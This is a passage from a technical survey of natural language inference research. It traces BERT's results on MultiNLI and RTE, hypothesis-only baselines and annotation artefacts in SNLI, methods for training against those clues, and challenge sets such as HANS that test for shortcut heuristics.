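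Networks that encode each sentence separately also improved. In 2016, an LSTM of this kind with 300-dimensional vectors scored 80.6%, so larger vectors and more weights could be enough to beat the lexicalised classifier without any attention between the sentences. But comparing the sentences word by word gave networks a lasting advantage. In April 2017, Rocktäschel found that the best SNLI score was 88.8%, 4.2 points above the best network with separate encoding.

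### BERT

ESIM and its predecessors learned almost everything except their word embeddings from the labelled pairs. Google's BERT learned much more before training on such pairs. It is a transformer, a network whose layers use self-attention to represent each word with weighted information from all the words in the input.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained the BERT network on books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words in all, without any entailment labels. This stage, called pretraining, had two tasks. In one, they selected 15% of the words or word fragments at random, hid most of them, and had the network predict the originals from the text on both sides. In the other, the network had to decide whether one passage followed another or came from somewhere else.

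When fine-tuned for natural language inference, BERT takes the premise and hypothesis as a single input, with a marker at the start and a separator between the sentences. A signal added to each word's embedding indicates which sentence the word belongs to. Self-attention covers the whole input, so the representation of each word can depend on words in the other sentence without a separate alignment step. The network calculates the label scores from its final list of numbers for the opening marker. In the larger version of BERT, this list has 1,024 numbers, so three labels require 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 new weights in a network of 340 million. Fine-tuning adjusts the pretrained weights as well as the new ones.

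BERT-large scored 86.7% on MultiNLI's matched test set and 85.9% on the mismatched set. ESIM had scored about 72%, and GPT, OpenAI's earlier pretrained transformer, had scored 82.1% and 81.4%. Individual annotators agree with the gold label 89% of the time, about two points above BERT's score on the matched set.

BERT-base, the smaller version, is about the same size as GPT and scored 84.6% on the matched set. GPT reads only from left to right, so each word can take in information only from the words before it. To test whether this matters, Devlin and colleagues pretrained versions of BERT-base on the same text and compared them on MultiNLI's development set:

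| Version of BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.4% |
| Without the task about following passages | 83.9% |
| Without that task, and reading only left to right | 82.1% |

Reading in both directions raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Size had a larger effect, with accuracy rising from 77.9% with three layers to 86.6% with 24 wider ones. These tests compare pretrained networks of different kinds and sizes. None of them trained BERT on MultiNLI from scratch, so they do not measure the total contribution of pretraining.

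### What end-to-end training removed

The 2015 attention network needed no language-specific processing beyond splitting the text into words. It used no parser, part-of-speech tagger, WordNet or negation detector, so mistakes in those tools could not affect its answers. It also used no hand-designed features such as word overlap.

It still used word2vec embeddings, which were learned from other text, and training on SNLI adjusted embeddings only for words that word2vec didn't cover. The match-LSTM and decomposable attention also used fixed embeddings, from GloVe. These networks' knowledge that "dogs" and "puppies" have similar uses therefore came from outside SNLI, and "end-to-end" describes the path from the embeddings to the label.

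Some of the older design work also continued in another form. ESIM includes the difference and product of two lists because its designers expected these to be informative, much as earlier designers had chosen word overlap. The model learned how to use them during training, but leaving them out lowered accuracy by a full point.

BERT also dropped these comparisons, but it relied more heavily on outside text than any of the earlier networks. It learned English from ordinary text that nobody had annotated for the purpose, whereas feature-based recognisers had relied on dictionaries and parsers.

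### Back to the RTE data

SNLI and MultiNLI have hundreds of thousands of training pairs, so success on them does not show that neural networks could do well on the old RTE challenges. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks, made it possible to check. Its RTE task pooled the data from RTE-1, RTE-2, RTE-3 and RTE-5 and merged any neutral and contradiction labels into "not entailment". It left out RTE-4, which was not public, and RTE-6 and RTE-7, whose search tasks did not fit the format. This gave about 2,500 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. Guessing would score about 50% on the test pairs, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

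The table compares scores on this task with scores on MultiNLI's matched test set. ELMo, in the third and fourth rows, is a pretrained LSTM that produces an embedding for each word based on the sentence it appears in.

| Network | MultiNLI, matched | GLUE's RTE task |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 70.3% | 52.8% |
| The same with attention | 74.2% | 51.9% |
| The same with attention and ELMo | 76.9% | 50.4% |
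| The same with attention and ELMo, trained on all GLUE tasks together | 74.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT | 82.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT with an intermediate training task | 80.7% | 69.1% |
| BERT-base | 84.6% | 66.4% |
| BERT-large | 86.7% | 70.1% |

Before BERT, neural networks did badly on the RTE task, and the best of those Wang and colleagues tested reached 59.2%. Networks trained on RTE pairs alone barely beat guessing. Attention didn't help on RTE, though it did on MultiNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs. Training a network with attention and ELMo on all the GLUE tasks, including MultiNLI, raised its RTE score by 8.5 points.

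Pretraining on ordinary text was not always enough. GPT did well on MultiNLI but scored only 56.0% on RTE. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (2018) proposed an extra stage between pretraining and the final task, in which the network trains on a large labelled dataset. It tested this with MultiNLI, SNLI, a collection of paired questions, and a task of spotting fake sentences. *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (2019) lists GPT's RTE score with such a stage as 69.1%, a gain of 13 points for the same pretrained network, though its MultiNLI score fell slightly. The extra labelled data therefore seems to have taught GPT something it could not learn from 2,500 RTE pairs, perhaps what the task itself requires.

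BERT-large reached 70.1% without this extra stage. BERT-base scored 10 points more than GPT, a network of about the same size, so the change in pretraining made a large difference when labelled pairs were scarce. BERT-large had the further advantages of being bigger and of being fine-tuned several times. Devlin and colleagues found that its fine-tuning was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they kept the run that did best on the development set.

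Without an intermediate training task, BERT seems only to have drawn level with the feature-based recognisers on the data they were built for. It scored 70.1%, while the best entries that answered every pair had scored 58.6% in RTE-1, just over 75% in RTE-2 and 80.4% in RTE-3, an average of about 71%. The comparison is rough because this average leaves out RTE-5, uses a different winner for each year, and includes a program that had learned from 200,000 extra examples. With an intermediate task, BERT went well past the feature-based systems. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* reported a score of about 80% in November 2018, three years after neural networks took the lead on SNLI.

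## How much of the score can be earned without reading the premise?

A classifier can label about two-thirds of SNLI's test pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. Researchers measure this by training it on only the hypotheses and their labels, then testing it on new hypotheses. If the hypotheses held no clues to the labels, this hypothesis-only baseline would do no better than always giving the most common label.

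Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran the test in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* using fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and neighbouring word pairs.

| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

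Two other classifiers, one of them decomposable attention without the premise, gave similar results. This makes the early SNLI scores look less impressive. The lexicalised classifier's 78.2% is 44 points above the majority-class baseline but only 11 points above fastText. Its features included the words and neighbouring word pairs of the hypothesis, which fastText also used.

### Clues in the wording

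Gururangan and colleagues call such clues annotation artefacts, meaning patterns that reveal the label and result from how the dataset was written. They attribute the artefacts to shortcuts that crowd workers took to write three hypotheses quickly for each premise.

A worker could contradict a caption about an activity by writing that nobody was there or that the person was asleep, so "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" are signs of contradiction. So is "cat", probably because many of the photos show dogs. Workers often wrote entailments by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". They wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a plausible detail, such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason or purpose for the action.

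The two-dogs example in SNLI's instructions uses several of the same tricks, with "animals outdoors" in its entailed hypothesis and "to catch a stick" in its neutral one. Gururangan and colleagues think this example probably primed the workers, but they didn't test this by collecting hypotheses with a different example.

The length of the hypothesis is another clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Adding a detail to make a hypothesis neutral also makes it longer, and deleting words from the caption is an easy way to write an entailment.

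To find the words most closely tied to each label, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Word counts from Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, can serve as an example. In a portion of SNLI with 133,629 training pairs, 1,747 hypotheses contain "sleeping", and 84% of these, or about 1,467, are contradictions. The probability of "sleeping" and contradiction together is therefore 1,467 / 133,629, or 0.0110. The probability of "sleeping" is 0.0131, and the probability of contradiction is about a third:

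PMI = log [ 0.0110 / (0.0131 × 0.333) ] ≈ log 2.52 ≈ 0.92

"Sleeping" thus occurs in contradictions about two and a half times as often as it would by chance. A word unrelated to the label would score 0, and a word that occurred only in contradictions would score log 3, or about 1.10.

Rare words can get high PMI scores from few examples. "Humans" occurs only 128 times in the same data, but 95% of those hypotheses are entailments, so its PMI is 1.05. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of every word-label pair. This lowers the PMI of "Humans" to 0.44 but that of "sleeping" only to 0.83, so common clues rank first.

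Even the common clues cover few pairs. None of the five top-ranked words for contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the 67% must come from many different clues. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between the words, and found, for example, that 99.7% of hypotheses containing "tall human" are neutral. A classifier that used only such patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, nearly as high as fastText.

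### Easy and hard pairs

The hypothesis-only test measures clues in the data, but it doesn't show whether a network trained on both sentences uses them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two, calling a pair easy if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis and hard if it had not. They then trained three networks on the complete pairs and scored each on both subsets of SNLI. The third network, DIIN, also compares the two sentences word by word.

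| Network | All pairs | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

The overall score is an average of the two subsets, weighted by their size. About 67% of the pairs are easy, since that was fastText's accuracy:

decomposable attention: 0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4 = 61.9 + 22.9 = 84.8
ESIM: 0.67 × 92.6 + 0.33 × 71.3 = 62.0 + 23.5 = 85.6

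Both results are within 0.2 points of the published scores.

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the networks "rely heavily" on artefacts, partly because the networks got most of their correct answers on easy pairs. This is weak evidence, because easy pairs make up two-thirds of the test, so a network equally good at easy and hard pairs would also get most of its correct answers on easy ones. The gap of more than 20 points between easy and hard pairs is better evidence.

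But the hard scores also show that the networks used the premise. A network that gave the same answers as fastText would score 0% on the hard pairs, which are the ones fastText got wrong, but decomposable attention scored 69.4%. It would probably score higher on pairs without any clues, because the clues in a hard pair often point to the wrong label. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring. It entails the hypothesis, which describes a gentleman "with no chest hair", even though 82.7% of hypotheses containing "no" are contradictions.

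Hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. If the gold label is wrong or debatable, a sensible guess from the hypothesis is more likely to count as an error, so such pairs will tend to end up in the hard subset. Gururangan and colleagues did not report how well people do on the two subsets, so we cannot attribute the whole 23-point gap to artefacts.

Later networks improved most on the hard pairs. Liu and colleagues retrained ESIM, which scored 87.6% on all of SNLI and 75.2% on the hard subset. RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer closely based on BERT, scored 91.7% and 82.7%, a gain of 4.1 points overall and 7.5 on the hard pairs. If it had only become better at spotting clues in the hypothesis, it would have gained less on the hard pairs than overall.

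### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. For each dataset, they trained a separate LSTM that reads the hypothesis in both directions. The MultiNLI scores below are for its matched development set, and the others are for test sets.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
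|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them to fit a label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | People wrote them to fit a label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Templates about the participants in an event | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | Answers to science questions, reworded as statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% |
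| SICK | Edited captions | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only network beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people were asked to write. It doubled the baseline on SNLI and beat it by more than half on MultiNLI, compared with a third or less elsewhere. In percentage points, however, it gained slightly more on SPR than on MultiNLI, so hypotheses written on request are not the only ones that contain clues to the label.

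SPR's hypotheses are claims such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can judge these without a premise, because experts are people and campaigns are not. The hypothesis-only network scored 86.6%, while the best published result for programs that used both sentences was 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues consider this a different kind of bias, since it reflects real knowledge of the world. Such pairs still don't test whether a program can use the premise.

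In FN+, bad grammar was often the clue. Replacing a word with a poor paraphrase produces sentences such as "That is the road the system works", which are usually labelled "not entailed". Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly marked as not entailed, 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly marked as entailed.

The network did no better than always guessing the most common label on SICK, ADD-1, MPE and DPR. All four have 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the network may have had too few examples to learn any clues. SICK does contain some. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019), Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only network on SNLI and tested it on SICK. It ranked a pair with a given label above one without it 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the clues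 in SNLI therefore also work on SICK, although nobody wrote SICK's sentences to fit a label.

### Could ignore, or do ignore?

A pair can contain a clue and still be a valid example. "Nobody is swimming" does contradict a caption about people swimming, and a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues make this point themselves, and say the problem is that some kinds of contradiction or entailment are too common in the dataset as a whole. A network that labels such a pair correctly may have compared the two sentences, used the clue, or done both.

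Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training an NLI model to training a person on examples that contain clues to the answer. The person has to rely on the clues if the premises are hidden, but may learn to do the task properly if the premises are shown too. A hypothesis-only score shows what is possible without the premise, but it comes from a different network than the one researchers want to evaluate.

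"Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't" (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tests whether a model uses the premise even when the hypothesis alone gives clues to the label. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI with only the hypothesis and 91% with both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger selected test pairs that either the hypothesis-only network or a simple bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly, since these hypotheses were the most likely to contain such clues. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was. In one pair, the original premise has a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The new premise has her sitting on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes entailment.

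A network that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and get every edited pair wrong. RoBERTa, trained on both sentences of the original pairs, did much better. Each row in the table covers 50 pairs.

| Change of correct label | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|
| Contradiction to entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction to neutral | 78% |
| Neutral to contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment to neutral | 76% |
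| Entailment to contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral to entailment | 42% |

RoBERTa's average score is 73%, which is good evidence that it used the premise, but this is 18 points below its score on the ordinary test. Debatable edits may explain some of the drop, since the second annotator's labels did not always match the intended ones (κ = 0.78).

Srikanth and Rudinger report accuracy "consistently" above 70%, but accuracy in the last row is 42%. That row has only 50 pairs, which gives a standard error of about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points from the other rows. The network often still answered "neutral" after the new premise had made the hypothesis true. This may be because neutral hypotheses contain added details, and the network had learned that hypotheses with such details are rarely entailed.

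Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used an automatic test that covers many more pairs. They took pairs that a network had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one chosen at random from another pair. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the answer should change to neutral. They defined the network's attentiveness as the share of answers that changed.

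When the premise was replaced with one unrelated to the hypothesis, networks changed their answers at least 97% of the time on the RTE data, where the hypothesis alone reveals little about the answer. On MultiNLI, the figure ranged from 46.9% to 81.8% across 12 networks. T5-large changed 71.5% of its answers, so it kept more than a quarter of them. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 of these altered MultiNLI pairs by hand and found that the answer should have changed in every one.

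Networks trained on data with clues in one text did not always learn to ignore the other. In SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, a network could do well without one of the two texts, but networks trained on both still changed their answers at least 97% of the time when the texts no longer matched. This supports Srikanth and Rudinger's argument that a strong partial-input baseline proves nothing by itself about networks trained on the full input. But the second half of their title, "but they don't", is too strong, because although RoBERTa usually used SNLI's premises, networks trained on MultiNLI often answered as if the premise did not matter.

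Elazar and colleagues could not run their test on SNLI, because neutral was the right label for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked. SNLI treats the premise and hypothesis as descriptions of the same photo, so a random premise about a man pointing at a chalkboard contradicts a hypothesis about a person hiking. The evidence on SNLI therefore comes mainly from the hard subset and the 300 edited pairs.

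### Training against the clues

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy pairs from the training set to remove artefacts can create new ones. For example, removing all contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels. Deletion also removes useful information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

Liu and colleagues tried a milder version, removing every training pair with a pattern that occurred with one label at least 80% of the time. This left 67% of SNLI's training set. ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2% on the full test set but rose from 68.2% to 70.9% on their own hard subset, which is stricter than the one described above. With a threshold of 50%, only 4% of the training pairs remained, and ESIM scored 65.3% on the full test set.

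Zhang and colleagues kept all the pairs but gave them different weights in training. Let P(y | h) be the probability of a pair's label y given only its hypothesis h. The weight is:

w = 1 / P(y | h)

Suppose 100 pairs have very similar hypotheses about somebody sleeping, and 90 are contradictions, five are entailments and five are neutral. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each of the others gets 1/0.05, or 20. The total weight is then 100 for every label (90 × 1.11 = 5 × 20 = 100), so the hypothesis no longer favours any label. In practice, a hypothesis-only version of BERT estimated the probabilities, and the weights were smoothed because a small error in a probability close to zero can make a weight enormous.

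With one level of smoothing, DIIN's score on SNLI's hard pairs rose from 73.8% to 76.0%, but its score on easy pairs fell from 93.5% to 87.3%, and its overall score fell from 87.0% to 83.6%. If the method works, the SNLI score should fall, because clues that help on the training set also help on the test set. A dataset with different clues is a better check. On JOCI, where the clues from MultiNLI are misleading, the method raised the accuracy of a MultiNLI-trained network from 41.2% to 48.8%. The gain was much smaller on SICK, where the SNLI-trained network improved from 52.1% to 53.5%, still less than it would have scored by always answering "neutral".

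For each MultiNLI training pair labelled entailment or contradiction, Elazar and colleagues added another with the same hypothesis, a random premise and the label neutral. T5-large's attentiveness, meaning how often it responded to a change of premise, rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the ordinary development set stayed at 89.3%. MultiNLI accuracy therefore could not distinguish a network that often ignored the premise from one that rarely did. However, the network may only have learned to answer "neutral" when the premise and hypothesis share few words, as they usually do when the premise is random. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a network that relies on word overlap can do very well on their test.

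A more recent attempt uses a method called product of experts, which goes back to work by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer in 2019. In its usual form, researchers multiply the main network's probabilities by those of a hypothesis-only network during training, then use the main network alone for testing. If the hypothesis-only network already gets a pair right, the main network has little left to learn from it. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, uses the name for something closer to Zhang and colleagues' weighting. Apart from a small constant, the weight is:

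w = 1 / c^1.5

Here c is the hypothesis-only network's confidence in the label it rates most probable. Before rescaling, a confidence of 0.87 gives a weight of 1.2 and a confidence of 0.38 gives 4.3. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' formula, this one does not depend on whether that label is correct. It therefore also reduces the weight of pairs in which a strong clue is misleading, which should be among the most useful for training a network not to rely on the clue.

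Mathew's network scored 89.1% on SNLI, compared with 89.3% after ordinary training, and its agreement with the hypothesis-only network fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. A perfect program would agree with the hypothesis-only network exactly as often as that network was right, so interpreting these figures requires knowing that network's accuracy. Mathew gives it as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. The higher figure is impossible, because two networks that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the pairs must agree on at least 57.7 + 89.1 − 100 = 46.8% of them, which is more than the reported 45.00%. If the lower figure is correct, the new training reduced agreement to about the level of a perfect program. But a hypothesis-only network that scores 45.8% has missed most of the clues that gave fastText 67.0%, so the result is weak evidence of how far the main network still relied on those missed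 clues.

### Drawing the premise

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, did not train on labelled pairs. They used an image generator to draw the premise and then compared the hypothesis with the picture. In one version, a program measured how similar each of the three hypotheses was to the picture, and they labelled the most similar one entailment, the least similar one contradiction and the other neutral. In the second version, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the hypotheses using the picture. They tested both versions on samples of 276 easy and 285 hard pairs from SNLI.

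| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on NLI pairs | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o, without a picture | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o, with a picture | 90.6% | 74.7% |
| Similarity to the picture | 70.3% | 69.1% |

The similarity method was almost equally accurate on both samples, but it was the least accurate method on each. When GPT-4o worked from pictures, it lost about 16 points on the hard pairs, as many as RoBERTa, so drawing the premise did not by itself close the gap. Most of the loss was on neutral pairs. If the premise says that three men are standing by the water, the picture has to show a lake, a river or the sea, so a neutral hypothesis that puts them by a lake looks either true or false.

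GPT-4o without pictures lost 10.7 points on the hard pairs, even though Ignatev and colleagues had not trained it on SNLI. Either it had already learned from SNLI, which is possible because the corpus is public, or the hard pairs are inherently more difficult, which explains part of the gap.

They also replaced every premise with "Something is happening" and checked how often each method still gave the original label. RoBERTa did so for 51.4% of the easy pairs and 28.1% of the hard ones, and GPT-4o with pictures for 45.5% and 37.0%. The smaller difference suggests GPT-4o relied less on clues in the hypothesis.

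### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often have language models write their test items, which could avoid the habits of hurried crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions to three models from 2023, then trained BERT on only the hypotheses those models wrote.

| Author of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 72% |
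| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The models used the same shortcuts as people when writing hypotheses, but more consistently. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in over 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, more than a fifth of the total. Words from the example in the instructions also recur, with "couch" a sign of contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses and "catch" a sign of a neutral label in Llama's. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on the workers' own (72%).

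Proebsting and Poliak nevertheless agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. A dataset can therefore have almost all its labels correct and still be nearly useless for testing whether a program uses the premise.

Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, tried to prevent these problems in a set of 2,160 pairs about Southeast Asian culture, which GPT-5.2 wrote and native speakers checked. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis that he bought a bedding item is labelled a contradiction because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to keep the three hypotheses for each premise within four words of each other in length, not to make contradictions by adding "not", and not to use words such as "might" in neutral hypotheses. They then kept only pairs that two classifiers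 got wrong. In the first round, 492 of 23,712 pairs passed.

To check SEA-NLI for remaining clues, Chomphooyod and colleagues asked two language models to label its hypotheses without the premises. The models' F-measures, averaged over the three labels, were between 21% and 29%, compared with 77% to 88% when they had both sentences. The researchers took scores below 33%, the level of random guessing, as evidence that SEA-NLI has few artefacts. But a sensible reader with no premise would answer "neutral" every time, which gives an average F-measure of 17% when the three labels are equally common. The models had also never been trained on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, so they could not learn its particular clues the way fastText learned SNLI's.

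A rule that labels the longest hypotheses entailment and the shortest neutral did better than the language models. It scored 51% on SEA-NLI before any filtering. After filtering, it scored 39% on the normal part and 54% on the hard part, which consists of pairs that GPT-5.2 had to rewrite to get past the two classifiers. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the high score on the hard part to its larger share of entailments. If so, the filtering made the labels less balanced and left a new clue, much as Gururangan and colleagues had warned.

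## Do high-scoring models draw the inferences or follow shortcuts?

Networks that scored well on SNLI and MultiNLI in 2018 and 2019 often relied on shortcuts. On simple pairs for which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy fell by 22 to 33 points in one test and to almost zero in another. Larger pretrained networks relied on the shortcuts less, even when trained on the same labelled pairs.

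To build a test of this kind, called a challenge set, researchers first guess the shortcut, such as answering "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. They then write pairs on which that rule fails but which are otherwise easy, and compare a network's accuracy on them with its ordinary test score. It also helps to include pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer. A network that follows the shortcut should do well on those and badly on the others, while one that has trouble with the sentences themselves should do badly on both.

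Unlike a hypothesis-only test, a challenge set shows how a network trained on both sentences behaves when a shortcut and the correct answer disagree.

### One changed word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested whether networks could draw inferences that depend on how the meanings of common words are related. They took premises from SNLI's training set and changed one word or short phrase to make each hypothesis. A man holding a saxophone became a man holding an electric guitar, which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same photo. A very sad girl became a very unhappy girl, which is an entailment.

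The networks had seen all the replacement words in SNLI's training set. Replacing "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan can produce nonsense such as "Michael Syria", so the researchers kept a new word only if it occurred next to its neighbour at least ten times in Wikipedia. Three crowd workers then checked each pair. People found the new pairs easier than SNLI's, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

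| Program | SNLI | One changed word |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| An LSTM network that encodes each sentence separately | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM, a version of ESIM with WordNet | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet rule | – | 85.8% |

The WordNet rule, which requires no training, looks up the original word and its replacement. It outputs "entailment" if the new word is a synonym or a broader term, "neutral" if it is narrower, and "contradiction" if the two are opposites or closely related words under the same broader term. The rule has an advantage because its input identifies which word changed, and it could not process ordinary SNLI pairs.

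KIM, which adds WordNet to ESIM, is a fairer comparison because it has to find the relevant words itself. It scored less than one point higher than ESIM on SNLI but 18 points higher on the new set. End-to-end networks did without the dictionaries that feature-based recognisers used and had not fully replaced that knowledge, though this barely affected their SNLI scores.

The comparison with the WordNet rule depends heavily on the mix of labels. Contradictions make up 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any program in the table. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and advise against using the set for training or as a main test. Their scores by type of word show how much it matters:

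| Type of replacement | Pairs | Decomposable attention | ESIM | KIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Rooms | 595 | 59.2% | 69.4% | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| Countries | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 70.8% | 100% |
| Ordinals, such as "fifth" | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 92.1% | 70.5% |

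Synonyms are the only type that consists mainly of entailments. Across all the other types, ESIM scores about 61% and the WordNet rule about 88%. If synonyms made up half of the test, ESIM would score about 80.5% and the rule about 79%, so the rule's 20-point lead would disappear. However, ESIM's near-perfect score on synonyms is weak evidence that it has learned which words are synonyms. A network that answered "entailment" whenever two sentences were almost identical would score just as well, and ESIM's many errors on contradictions suggest that it often did this.

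Word embeddings probably added to the problem, since "Mexico" and "Peru" have similar embeddings even though a photo taken in one country was not taken in the other. Decomposable attention, which keeps its embeddings fixed, correctly classified 46% of the contradictory word pairs with moderately similar embeddings, but only 20% of those with nearly identical embeddings.

ESIM adjusts its embeddings during training, and its accuracy on a word pair depended on how often that pair appeared in the training data. The table shows the number of contradictions in SNLI's training set that have the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis.

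| Training contradictions with the word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.2% |
| 1 to 4 | 70.6% |
| 5 to 9 | 91.4% |
| 10 to 49 | 92.1% |
| 50 to 99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM could therefore learn from as few as five examples that two words exclude each other, but it was usually wrong about pairs it had not seen. In this respect it resembled the lexicalised classifier of 2015, which had a separate feature for each pair of words. Learning each pair separately is an inefficient way to learn that no two planets are the same, because eight planets form 28 pairs.

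Pretraining mostly solved this problem. In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on the same pairs. BERT-base scored 92.2% and BERT-large 94.2%, about the same as the human estimate. Different training data could explain part of the gain, because ESIM reached 74.9% when trained on MultiNLI and SNLI together. BERT had no access to WordNet, so most of the rest probably came from the large amount of ordinary text it was pretrained on.

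### Three syntactic shortcuts

BERT did much worse on a test of sentence structure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MultiNLI used three heuristics, or rules of thumb:

| Heuristic | Rule | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". |
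| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words. | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced". |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree. | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it. The first applies the word-overlap measure of the early RTE recognisers with a cut-off of 100%.

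The challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce entailments, on which the heuristic is right, and five produce non-entailments, on which it is wrong. One non-entailment template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

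McCoy and colleagues chose the words so that every noun made sense with every verb. Otherwise the templates could have produced hypotheses such as "The book read the student", which a network could reject without using the premise. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MultiNLI's training set. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment, because the difference was often unclear in these pairs.

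They trained four networks on MultiNLI. One was SPINN, which combines words by following a parse tree.

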